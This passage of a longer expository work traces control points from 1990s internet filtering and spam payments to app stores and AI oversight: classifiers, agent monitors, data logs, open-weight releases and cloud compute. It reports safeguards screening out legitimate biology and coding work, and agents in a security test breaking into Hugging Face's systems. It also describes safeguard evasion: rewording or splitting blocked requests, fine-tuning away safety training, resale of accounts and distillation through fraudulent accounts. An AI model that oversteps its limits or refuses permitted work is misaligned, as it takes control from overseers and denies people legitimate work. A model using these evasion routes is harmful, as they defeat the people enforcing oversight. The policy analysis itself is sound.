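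Bavarian prosecutors then charged Felix Somm, the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary, over the material that members could still access. By the end of the trial the prosecutors themselves were asking for an acquittal, but in May 1998 a Munich court convicted him and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. An appeal court overturned the conviction in November 1999. Somm had neither written nor selected the messages, and the computers that stored them for CompuServe were in the United States, but he was within the prosecutors' reach.

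Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, two American law professors, generalized this pattern in their book *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). They argued that governments can regulate a network without borders, which many early users had believed impossible. In their account, a government rarely needs to reach the foreign speaker or seller, because it can pressure intermediaries within its own territory, such as access providers, search engines and banks. The control does not have to be perfect, because although a determined person will get around it, most people give up when something becomes expensive or inconvenient.

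One of their main cases concerned Yahoo, whose American auction site carried Nazi memorabilia that French law banned from display. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from these auctions. Yahoo said it could not tell where its visitors were, but a panel of experts found that it could locate most of them. An American court declined to enforce the French order. Yahoo, which had a subsidiary in France, removed the items anyway.

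### Where along the path

Zittrain had already mapped the places where a state could intervene as data travels from a source to a reader: the source, the source's access provider, the large networks in the middle, the reader's access provider and the reader's computer. He found obstacles to intervention at each of them.

The source is the most clearly responsible party, and established companies usually comply with the law. One American law requires pornographers to keep records of their performers' ages. In December 2002 a Google search for that law's number returned about 113,000 results, most of them statements of compliance on pornographic websites. Individuals are harder to deter because they may be anonymous, live abroad or assume that nobody will bother to prosecute one person among millions. The source's access provider or host is easier to find, but customers it expels can move to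 a more permissive one, as spammers did. Filters on the reader's computer work when someone else owns the computer, and by 2000, 40 percent of large and medium-sized American firms blocked some websites at work. Adults seldom install filters to restrict their own access.

That left the reader's access provider, which is local, so a court can reach its equipment and money. By the end of 2000 the ten largest American providers took more than 66 percent of the market's revenue. China and Saudi Arabia were already filtering the web at this point. Access providers met several of the earlier tests for a chokepoint. They were fairly few, they could refuse traffic, and most households would not change provider to reach one blocked page. But the data they handled was labelled with numerical addresses, from which they could learn little about the content.

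Pennsylvania tried the approach in February 2002. Its new law required access providers to block child pornography within five business days of a notice from the attorney general or face criminal penalties. WorldCom, a large provider, refused to act on informal notices, so the attorney general obtained a court order covering five sites. Some disappeared after WorldCom contacted their hosts, and WorldCom blocked two others. Like CompuServe seven years earlier, WorldCom said it could not limit a block to customers in one place, so it blocked the sites for its subscribers everywhere.

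Many unrelated websites share one numerical address, so blocking the address blocks them all. One of the pages in the order was on Terra, a Spanish host with many other customers. If Terra had not removed the page, Pennsylvanians would have lost access to all the other pages there too. In 2004 a federal court struck down the law. *Using Technology to Prevent the Distribution of Child Pornography* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2015) reports that providers had blocked more than 1 million innocent websites while trying to block fewer than 400 illegal ones. The plaintiffs' statement, the ACLU's *Federal Court Strikes Down Pennsylvania Law That Blocked More Than One Million* (2004), adds that the court also found the law ineffective against child pornography.

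The procedure also lacked safeguards. A judge heard only the state's side and needed to find only "probable cause." Nobody had to notify the site's owner, and a block had no end date. Zittrain compared this to dumping a newspaper's deliveries before the publisher could object, and then banning every future edition from the same printing press. Anyone who tried to open a blocked site saw an ordinary connection failure. Lemberg (2003) reported in *The News Media & The Law* that the state kept secret the names of more than 700 sites it had ordered providers to block, so owners of lawful sites could not find out why visitors had stopped coming.

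Better technology can reduce overblocking. China had already begun to search the data itself for sensitive words, so a person who searched Google for Jiang Zemin, then China's president, could lose access to Google for a while. Zittrain expected American objections based on crude filters to weaken as providers learned to filter more precisely. He therefore put more weight on procedure. He wanted the owner to get notice and a chance to object, courts to review blocks regularly, and the public to be able to see what had been blocked and on whose authority. He thought that with these safeguards, filtering by the reader's provider had the best chance of bringing the internet close to the law that applied offline. He also warned that tools built for a narrow purpose in Pennsylvania would make broad censorship easier elsewhere.

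### Following spam to the bank

Crimes that make money depend on a business, which offered another place to look for control. In 2011, *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced the business behind junk email from the message to the delivery of the goods, to learn which part the sellers would find hardest to replace. Most efforts against spam dealt with one part of that business, such as filtering messages or closing websites.

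Between August and October 2010, researchers collected nearly 1 billion web links from spam. Some came from companies that fight spam, others from hijacked computers that the researchers ran under observation. Their software opened the links in ordinary browsers and grouped pages that looked alike. They concentrated on medicines, counterfeit luxury items and pirated software. They found only 45 sales organisations behind 69,002 domain names (web addresses such as example.com). These organisations supplied the shop pages, took the payments and paid the people who sent the spam a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale.

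The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, using a different prepaid Visa card each time, and the company that issued the cards told them which bank had asked for the money. The banks authorised 76 of the purchases, 56 went through to payment, and 49 of those led to a delivery. To stay within the law, the researchers ordered only medicines that needed no prescription and software for which they already held a licence, and they spent no more than $277 with any one organisation.

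One of the trails began on 27 October, when a network of hijacked computers called Grum sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a domain name registered in Russia nine days earlier. A machine in China directed the browser to a website in Brazil, which passed the customer to a payment page in Turkey. The money went to Azerigazbank in Baku. Ten days later a packet of pills arrived from Chennai, India.

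The researchers compared how concentrated each service was with how easily a seller could find another supplier:

| What the seller needs | Largest suppliers, by volume of spam | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar, almost 40 percent | Under $1 when bought in bulk; about 900 accredited registrars |
| Website hosting | One Romanian firm, just over 10 percent | From about $30 a month; thousands of hosts and millions of hijacked computers |
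| Bank that accepts card payments | Azerigazbank, over 60 percent; three banks together, over 95 percent | Days or weeks of checks, setup fees and money held back as security |

Sellers' banks were a better target than even a registrar with 40 percent of the spam. A seller could replace a lost domain name within minutes, but losing a bank account could stop sales for weeks, and few banks were willing to take such customers. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, they found that many sellers had changed banks but only one new bank had appeared.

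The 95 percent figure is a share of the spam for these three kinds of goods, not of all sales, and the researchers did not study gambling or pornography. They also assumed that each organisation used the same bank for all its websites, which their purchases supported with only two exceptions. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

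Levchenko and colleagues proposed blocking payments at the customers' banks rather than closing the sellers' accounts. The sellers' banks were in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis, where selling such goods was not necessarily illegal, and a seller could open a new account faster than each bank could be persuaded to act. Most of the customers were in Western countries, and their own banks had to approve every payment. Each card payment carries a code for the type of business, and 85 percent of the pharmacy purchases carried the correct one, so an American bank could refuse payments coded as online pharmacy sales if they were going to a blacklisted bank. A few undercover purchases would be enough to keep the blacklist up to date. American banks already refused some gambling payments in a similar way.

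### After the payments stopped

Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and trademark owners began sending it evidence from undercover purchases. In *Priceless*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) used these changes as a natural experiment. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy and 15 software organisations, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, and in all but a few cases the reported account disappeared within 30 days.

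The trade in pirated software was hit hardest. In November 2011 a large software maker started reporting the accounts of every organisation in the trade, including new ones as soon as they opened. One organisation, OEMPay, told the people who advertised for it that its bank had stopped working and asked them to send their traffic elsewhere. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that the sun was setting on the business, and a week later announced that all the pirated-software programmes had closed.

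The pharmacies had more money and faced less systematic pressure. McCoy and colleagues recorded what happened to their next test purchase after an account fell out of use. In 25 of the 32 cases where a pharmacy account had drawn a complaint, the payment went through a different bank. In only 4 cases, or 13 percent, all later purchases failed, compared with 18 percent for pharmacy accounts without complaints and 6 of 16 for software accounts with complaints. Complaints therefore made pharmacies change banks more often than they put pharmacies out of business. Changing banks was still expensive, because banks commonly kept 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months as security, and a seller who lost the account could forfeit more than $1 million.

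Sellers also tried to avoid detection. Some telephoned new customers or demanded a copy of an identity card, which kept out investigators but also drove away buyers. One advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were now going through. Other sellers removed the products of whichever company had complained, because only the owner of a trademark could report its misuse. One software seller ran its payments through a car rental agency in Spain. Sellers could not replace cards with Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin because too few customers would use them.

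The crackdown also made the trade harder to monitor. In 2010 close to 90 percent of the pharmacy payments carried the right business code, partly because nobody was using the codes to refuse payments. After Visa labeled the pharmacy codes high risk, sellers began to pose as grocers or cosmetics shops, and by the last two months of the study nearly 70 percent of the payments carried a wrong code.

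Later work supports the general finding. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that cutting off payments also limited services that flood a website with traffic for a fee. Google (2015) listed the disruption of payments to illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software shops among the successes of its academic partners. But the method works only against sellers who want money from ordinary consumers, so it would not have stopped the people who exchanged illegal pictures for free in CompuServe's newsgroups.

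Payment firms can also cut off people no court has found to have broken the law. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables. Zittrain's demands for notice, review and a public record were aimed at access providers under government orders, and a card company that refuses a customer under its own contract does not have to meet them.

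### Closed platforms on top of open protocols

The internet's protocols specify how computers exchange data, but they leave out much of what a business needs, such as a way for customers to find it and pay it. Firms that supplied the missing parts could set their own terms. Mobile phones gave them even more control, because the firm that designed or sold a phone could decide what ran on it.

Japan's largest mobile operator, NTT DoCoMo, launched i-mode in February 1999. Its phones displayed pages written in a simplified version of HTML, the language of web pages. Almost anyone could publish a page, and users could visit it by typing its address. But only sites that DoCoMo approved appeared in the phone's menu, and only they could charge customers through the phone bill. DoCoMo kept 9 percent of those charges, while France Télécom had kept about a third on Minitel. DoCoMo could afford to take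 a smaller share because it also charged users for the data they sent and received, whichever site they visited.

Operators in Europe and the United States built similar menus, called portals, such as Vodafone live! in 2002. They had strong control over the phones, which they bought in bulk and sold below cost to customers who signed a contract. They chose the software on each phone and the services on its first screen, and generally took a larger share of sales than DoCoMo did. A company with a new game needed a separate agreement with each operator, as newspapers once had with CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL.

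Apple took this control away from the operators and kept much of it. When the iPhone went on sale in 2007, Apple told outside developers to write web applications to run in its browser, so the phone was at first more open to them than it later became. The App Store opened in July 2008 with about 500 apps. Apple reviewed every app and kept 30 percent of the price. Many developers welcomed the terms because one agreement covered customers in dozens of countries, and Apple already had the card details of millions of people who bought music from its iTunes store.

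Each part of this arrangement made the others harder to escape. An iPhone runs a program only if it carries a digital signature that Apple accepts, so the phone itself blocks any app Apple refuses. The store was the only ordinary way to install apps, and Apple required developers to use its payment system for digital goods sold inside them. A customer who disliked these rules had to buy a different phone and pay for many apps again. By contrast, people who left AOL in the 1990s kept their computers and could still write to friends who used it.

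Google's Android phones show that developers may still depend on an app store even when they are allowed to bypass it. Android users could install software from outside Google's store after changing a setting and dismissing warnings. In 2018 Epic Games released its game Fortnite this way to avoid Google's 30 percent commission. In 2020 it put the game in the store, complaining that Google's warnings and obstacles put outside software at a disadvantage. Fortnite was one of the world's most popular games, so a small developer had little hope of succeeding outside the store.

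Anyone can publish on the web without approval, but control settled in search, which largely determines what people find. By the late 2010s Google handled about nine in ten searches worldwide. It also paid to be the default search engine, including $1 billion to Apple in 2014. A European court ruling that year shows how much this mattered for oversight. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, wanted people to stop finding old newspaper notices about the sale of his property to pay debts. The Spanish data protection authority let the newspaper keep the pages because it had published them lawfully. The court held that Google could still have to remove them from the results of searches for his name, which was enough to hide them for most purposes.

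Email had become more open, but chat on Google and Facebook became more closed. Google's chat service, Google Talk, used an open protocol called XMPP and from 2006 let its users exchange messages with people on other companies' servers. In 2013 Google began replacing it with Hangouts, which didn't allow this. Facebook let people use outside programs to reach its chat service for some years, then stopped. AOL had been one of several services of similar size when it opened its mail, whereas Facebook by this time had more than a billion users, and connecting to smaller networks would have let them leave without losing their friends.

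In his essay for Brookings, Wheeler argues that the large platforms used openness to grow and then denied it to those who came after them. This fits Google's chat service well but Apple less well, since the App Store was closed from the start and still attracted developers. The closed store also benefited users. Apps that Apple had checked were less likely to contain viruses, and users could pay an unknown developer without sharing a card number.

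### An open base with gates above it

All these services ran on the same open protocols as TIAC, the small access provider started with a handful of credit cards. Thousands of firms could run websites on those protocols, while two companies controlled nearly all the app stores outside China. Open protocols therefore did not determine how many firms would control the services built on them. This is a problem for O'Reilly's argument that open connections can keep the market for AI open. Open connections did let newcomers in during the 1990s, when users already owned general-purpose computers and could install any browser.

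The internet's open base also did not determine where governments could apply pressure. Pennsylvania turned to access providers in 2002 because every page passed through them. As more websites encrypted their traffic during the 2010s, access providers could see less of what they carried, while app store operators could identify every app in their stores and remove it from a whole country at once. In July 2017 Apple removed many VPN (virtual private network) apps from its Chinese store, saying that they did not comply with Chinese regulations. A VPN gets around the filters at Chinese access providers by sending a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere. The developers of several of these apps were outside China, beyond the reach of its courts, but Apple had shops, customers and most of its assembly work in China.

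Two years later, protesters in Hong Kong were using an app called HKmap.live to see where the police were. Apple first rejected the app, then approved it. In October 2019, after criticism in Chinese state media, Apple removed it, saying people had used it to target officers. The map was also a website, which iPhone users could still open in their browser.

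## 2019 to 2026: what developers can control in a hosted model and in a downloadable one

Apple could remove HKmap.live from its store, but it had no control over the website. Since 2019, AI developers have had to choose whether to keep a similar kind of control over their models. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can deny a user access at any time, whereas one that publishes the weights has to settle most safety questions before release.

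### From GPT-2 to Muse Spark

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English. It withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam and fake news, and released the model in stages, starting with a version less than a tenth of the full size. By August two graduates of Brown University had trained and published a similar model. OpenAI published all 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

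OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and from June 2020 sold access through an API, citing as one reason that it could still respond to misuse after release. In spring 2021 it found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that Latitude ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to stop this, and Latitude added a filter.

In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The model ran on a home computer with a good graphics card, and its filter for explicit pictures was a separate program that users could switch off. In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not delete the ones people had already downloaded. In July it released the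 next version, Llama 2, to almost everyone.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, under a licence that allows almost any use. Other Chinese companies followed. Baidu, which had released nothing on Hugging Face's hub in 2024, released more than 100 models and other items there in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). OpenAI published two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025 but kept its best models hosted. Meta moved in the opposite direction, releasing Muse Spark in April 2026 through its own apps and an API, without the weights.

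How open to make a model is partly a commercial choice. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a developer that licenses its model to an app maker and expects a rival to appear later. Whatever the developer discloses helps the app maker adapt the model now, but some of it will also make the rival's model easier to adopt. As the app maker gains experience with the first model, it has more reason to stay. If that experience matters little, the developer does best to disclose everything and charge a high fee until the app maker leaves. If it matters more, the developer discloses less to keep the app maker. If it matters a great deal, the developer can lower its fee and disclose more again, though not everything.

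This is a mathematical model with one customer and one rival, and its "openness" includes documentation and tools as well as weights. The early history of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, fits its first case fairly well. The first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that Moonshot published the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. However, a company that switches back to closed models can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so Meta's turn to a closed model didn't affect existing copies of Llama.

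### One request to a hosted model

A security tester at a bank asks Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to write a program that exploits a flaw in the bank's login server, so she can find out whether the flaw would let an attacker in. A criminal could make the same request in the same words.

Anthropic, or the cloud company that sells the tester access, already has an account with her payment details. Her request first goes through classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into permitted and blocked categories. As Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains, these run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Building attack tools is one of the blocked categories. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request normally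 goes to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the tester sees a notice about the switch. A developer who uses the API gets no answer unless they have set up a fallback.

If a request passes the first check, the model starts to produce an answer, a process called inference. The model may refuse, because its developer trained it to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its rules on hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one prompt in twelve still got past Astra's training, which is why OpenAI adds other layers. Some of its classifiers examine activity inside the model rather than the text. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers high-risk, so two people can send the same prompt and get different answers.

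Anthropic can also stop an answer partway through. For agents, which act as well as write, OpenAI runs a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and halts a task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may review the action and continue, but over the API the task ends. The monitor is mainly meant to catch the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after agents in one of its security tests broke into Hugging Face's systems.

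| Step | What the developer can monitor | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Identity or payment details, and country | An account, or access to certain models |
| Input screening | The prompt, and anything else the model reads | The request, or an answer from the best model |
| Inference | Activity inside the model and its written reasoning | The task, through refusals trained into the model |
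| Output screening | The answer as it appears | The rest of the answer |
| Agent monitor | Each action | The next action, or the whole task |
| Logging | Patterns across many requests | Nothing at this step |
| Account review | The account's history | All further use |

All this screening hinders honest users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost every question about biology because it could not yet reliably tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. In Anthropic's tests, an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Patients can now ask about their lab results, but Fable still turns away professional drug developers.

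*Kimi K3*, which Moonshot AI published with the weights of the model of that name, reports how screening affected two competing models on 80 coding tasks, some of them related to security. Claude Fable 5 passed 13 tasks to a weaker model and refused one, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. Moonshot chose the tasks and sells a rival product, but the results show why a frustrated customer might prefer a model with less screening.

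### Who keeps the log

A developer can rarely detect a campaign of misuse from a single request. Someone may reword a blocked question until a version gets through, or split an attack into parts that look like routine work. To detect either tactic, the developer has to keep old requests and compare them.

By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic keeps conversations that its classifiers flag as violations for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. Hospitals, banks and law firms often can't let a supplier store their data, so both companies have offered approved customers "zero data retention", which means the text is deleted once the model has answered. These customers have been the hardest to monitor, but OpenAI still scans their images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for review.

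The two companies now treat these customers differently. Since 9 June 2026, anyone who uses Anthropic's most capable models has had to accept 30 days of storage for their conversations, even when they buy access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff can read stored conversations only in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Two months later, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced software that automatically compares related requests while the text stays on the customer's systems or under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type of risk and its severity.

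OpenAI's method protects privacy better, but it leaves the evidence with the customer, who may be the culprit and can decline to share it. OpenAI can still suspend the account based on the alert. It also reserves the right to give a particular customer written notice and then withdraw zero retention to investigate or prevent severe risks.

The developer does not always hold the log. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or through one of the two ways to buy it from Google, the cloud company processes the data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. An investigator who wants to know what the bank's tester asked may therefore need to go to Amazon rather than Anthropic.

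### After the download

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as a hosted model on its own platform, where the company could have taken every step in the table. Eleven days later it put the weights on Hugging Face, after which anyone with enough computing power could run K3 without contacting Moonshot.

Moonshot has no log of what people do with these copies and can't correct them. When Anthropic improved its biology classifier in August, the change immediately reached everyone using its own apps, and cloud platforms were due to get it later. If Moonshot finds a dangerous flaw in K3, it can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old one.

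A developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. In August 2024 Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image models, from its Hugging Face page. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working until their makers pointed them to someone else's copy.

Refusals that a developer trains into a model remain in the downloaded weights. But a user can change those weights through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. In 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The separate classifiers that protect a hosted model are even easier to leave out of a downloaded one, because the user decides whether to run them.

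Measures taken before release last longer. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for fine-tuning to restore. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that models trained this way withstood substantial retraining on biological threats, although the models could still use such information if someone put it in the prompt. A developer can also test the worst case while it can still withhold the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it remained below the company's own threshold for high risk.

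A developer can enforce its licence only against people it can find and sue. Meta's terms banned military use of Llama, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early version for military purposes. Meta said this use was unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it.

Large companies are easier to bind with a licence. K3's licence requires a business that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. A company that runs K3 for its own staff does not need one. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) quotes the clause and notes that the previous licence only required large companies to display Kimi's name.

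Moonshot presumably wants a share of the revenue, but Interconnected points out that the clause also gives the US government something to regulate. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading a published model as a transfer of information, which the government may have no power to prohibit. A contract between an American cloud provider and a Chinese company is plainly a business transaction, and the government could block it or put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

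A customer may see the developer's loss of control as an advantage. The polemical essay *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government should prefer to hold the weights itself, because no supplier can then withdraw the model or change its terms. This argument became stronger in June 2026, when a government order withdrew two hosted models.

### Which open models need a host

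The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. Developers often compress each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte. At that size, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The same calculation gives 1.4 TB for K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The actual download is 1.56 TB because some of the data takes more than 4 bits per parameter.

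| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model | 8 billion | 4 GB | A laptop |
| gpt-oss, larger version | 117 billion | 59 GB | One data-centre chip with 80 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Two desktop Macs with 512 GB each |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | One server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or two older servers |

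The software developer Awni Hannun ran the experiment with the Macs and called the speed "quite usable" (Willison, 2025). K3 needs more hardware than most enthusiasts have. It barely fits on one B300 server and needs at least 16 of the older B200 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) by vLLM, which makes a popular program for running models. vLLM's instructions for operators, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommend two servers for the still older H200.

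K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters to process each token, which is a word or part of a word. This reduces computation but not memory use. The next token may need different parameters, so all of them have to stay loaded in memory.

Most people who want to use K3 therefore go through a company that runs it. On the day of its release, Willison found seven hosts on the routing service OpenRouter, most of which charged the same price as Moonshot. Each host has much the same powers over its K3 customers as OpenAI has over its own. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that the five most used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight and Chinese. Their users chose to send prompts through intermediaries even though they could have downloaded the weights.

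Once a small model's file is on the user's computer, the model can run without a host. Hugging Face reports that the median size of downloaded open models in 2025 was 406 million parameters, small enough for a phone, while a few very large models raised the average to 20.8 billion. Automated systems that repeatedly download the same file inflate the count for small models. Even so, a rule that binds only hosts would miss a very large number of models in use.

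The largest models are also the most likely to have dangerous abilities, so the need for a host to run them helps oversight. This advantage may not last, because over time developers get the same abilities into smaller models and computers gain memory. A user whom every host has rejected can still rent a server and run the model there, where the cloud company normally can't see the prompts.

### Model hubs and the Civitai case

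Model hubs act earlier, when someone downloads a model. Hugging Face is by far the largest hub, with 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. The 200 most popular models, about 0.01 percent of the total, account for almost half of all downloads, so checking them would not take a large staff. A developer can also require people to give their names and wait for approval before they download a model.

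Hugging Face bans material such as child sexual abuse imagery and sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, and it has removed models for other reasons too. In June 2022 a YouTuber published GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on posts from one of 4chan's most hateful boards. Hugging Face first restricted access and then blocked all downloads, but people who already had the file kept it.

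Removing a popular model would also leave its variants in place. Xu and colleagues note that members of the hub had published more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. Many people download models from someone other than the developer. Models uploaded by unaffiliated individuals and small groups, who often compress models or adapt them to home computers, accounted for 39 percent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 percent before 2022.

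Civitai is a hub for image models that grew around Stable Diffusion. Its users shared thousands of small add-ons that teach an image model to imitate a style or a particular person, and some people used them to make sexual pictures of women without their consent. In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content. Its card processor was uncomfortable with explicit AI images and stopped serving it the next month anyway. Days later Civitai banned all models and images that depict real people, and told users that possible replacement processors required this.

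The processor got Civitai to adopt a stricter rule within days. Years of complaints had achieved much less. But part of the activity moved elsewhere, as it had with the spam-advertised pharmacies. The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that Civitai's users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, which earns its money from business customers and did not have the same problem with card payments. The processor had also objected to adult images in general, most of which were legal, so artists who had harmed nobody also lost the ability to pay by card.

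### Vetted users and banned countries

As hosted models became better at hacking and biology, developers began to sort customers by identity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes a scheme that OpenAI launched with automated identity checks in February 2026 and extended in April. Individuals prove their identity, companies apply for a whole team, and customers who provide further proof that they defend computer systems can get more access. The bank's tester could apply to a similar Anthropic scheme that covers its Opus models.

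OpenAI later set up two access tiers under the name Daybreak. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes the Blue tier as providing the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol with looser safeguards. The Red tier adds specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which accepts requests to find and exploit flaws, while general models often refuse them. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra could break into many well-protected systems without human guidance. It planned to give the model's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to Blue members.

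Some security firms use these models on behalf of clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists safeguards for such work, including an agreed scope for each test, logs and human oversight. The client never gets direct access to the model. The firm's role is close to what Kraakman called a chaperone, since the firm knows the client and handles the job from beginning to end.

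Biology is further behind. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that the company is setting up a programme with the US government to let life scientists use its most capable models, and that the first participants have enrolled. Other biologists are limited to Opus. Researchers Anthropic turns away can send feedback or apply again, which is much weaker than the independent review Zittrain wanted for blocked websites.

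Developers also exclude whole countries. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. Location checks miss a Chinese company's foreign branches, so in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies whose majority owners are based in such countries, wherever the companies operate. Civitai blocked British visitors in July 2025 to avoid the cost of complying with the UK's Online Safety Act.

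### Where closed access leaks

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but not who types the prompts. Resellers exploit this by opening accounts in permitted countries and selling access to people elsewhere. The developer still meets two of the tests for a chokepoint, because it can see every prompt and refuse any of them. It is less able to keep users from coming back, because its account records don't identify the reseller's customers, and a customer who loses one reseller's account can go to another.

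Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely use it to make small versions of their own large models, but a competitor can use it to copy some of a hosted model's abilities without obtaining the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. The average was fewer than 700 messages per account, no more than a busy programmer might produce in a few weeks, and many of the individual questions would also have looked ordinary.

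Anthropic now blocks attempts at distillation, as it does requests involving hacking and dangerous biology. It charges for these blocked distillation requests, even when the user receives no answer, to make coordinated attacks more expensive. Customers blocked by mistake also pay, although Anthropic says false alarms are rarer for distillation than for hacking.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much Claude contributed to the Chinese models. DeepSeek's low costs also came from engineering methods that it described in public reports, as Grogan points out, and K3 has a new architecture. But once a company publishes the weights of a model with abilities copied this way, people can use those abilities without the hosted model's screening, and the hosted developer can't reverse that even by suspending every account involved.

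## 2022 to 2026: chips and clouds as the point of oversight

A company that copies some of Claude's abilities through distillation still has to train its own model, and a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips weighs more than a tonne and has to pass through customs, whereas a model's weights can be copied across a border in minutes. Few firms can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of those on sale, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Since 2022 successive American administrations have therefore tried to oversee AI through compute, the computing power needed to train and run models.

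A government can act when someone buys chips or when someone rents them. Many developers rent, because most can't afford to build a data centre with tens of thousands of chips. A cloud provider deals with its customer for as long as the job runs, whereas a sale happens once.

### Four roles for the cloud

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that clouds act as intermediaries between governments and the developers of frontier models, in four roles:

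| Role | What the cloud does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the models and data on its machines | Stops an intruder from copying unreleased weights |
| Record keeper | Notes who used how much compute, and when | Helps investigators trace an incident to a customer |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether their reports are true | Compares a developer's declared training run with its bill |
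| Enforcer | Limits or ends a customer's access | Turns away a developer that lacks a required licence |

Airlines already do similar work for aviation security when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. The proposal also covers companies that train models in their own data centres, so developers could not avoid the rules that way.

Cloud providers already collect much of the information they would need for oversight. They bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip working for one hour, and they know how fast each chip is, so they can estimate how many operations (additions and multiplications) a job has used.

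Basic technical data can also indicate the type of job. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot service runs on many smaller groups of chips, with demand that varies through the day. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could probably learn to tell the two apart without reading the customer's code or data, although a customer might try to disguise a job. Providers can't currently confirm which texts a model learned from, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless the customer gives them access to the code and data.

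### The size of a large training run

In 2023 the US government chose 10^26 operations as the point at which a developer had to report a training run. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic figure for Nvidia's H100. The run then takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. With more chips the developer finishes sooner, but the total stays the same:

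| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
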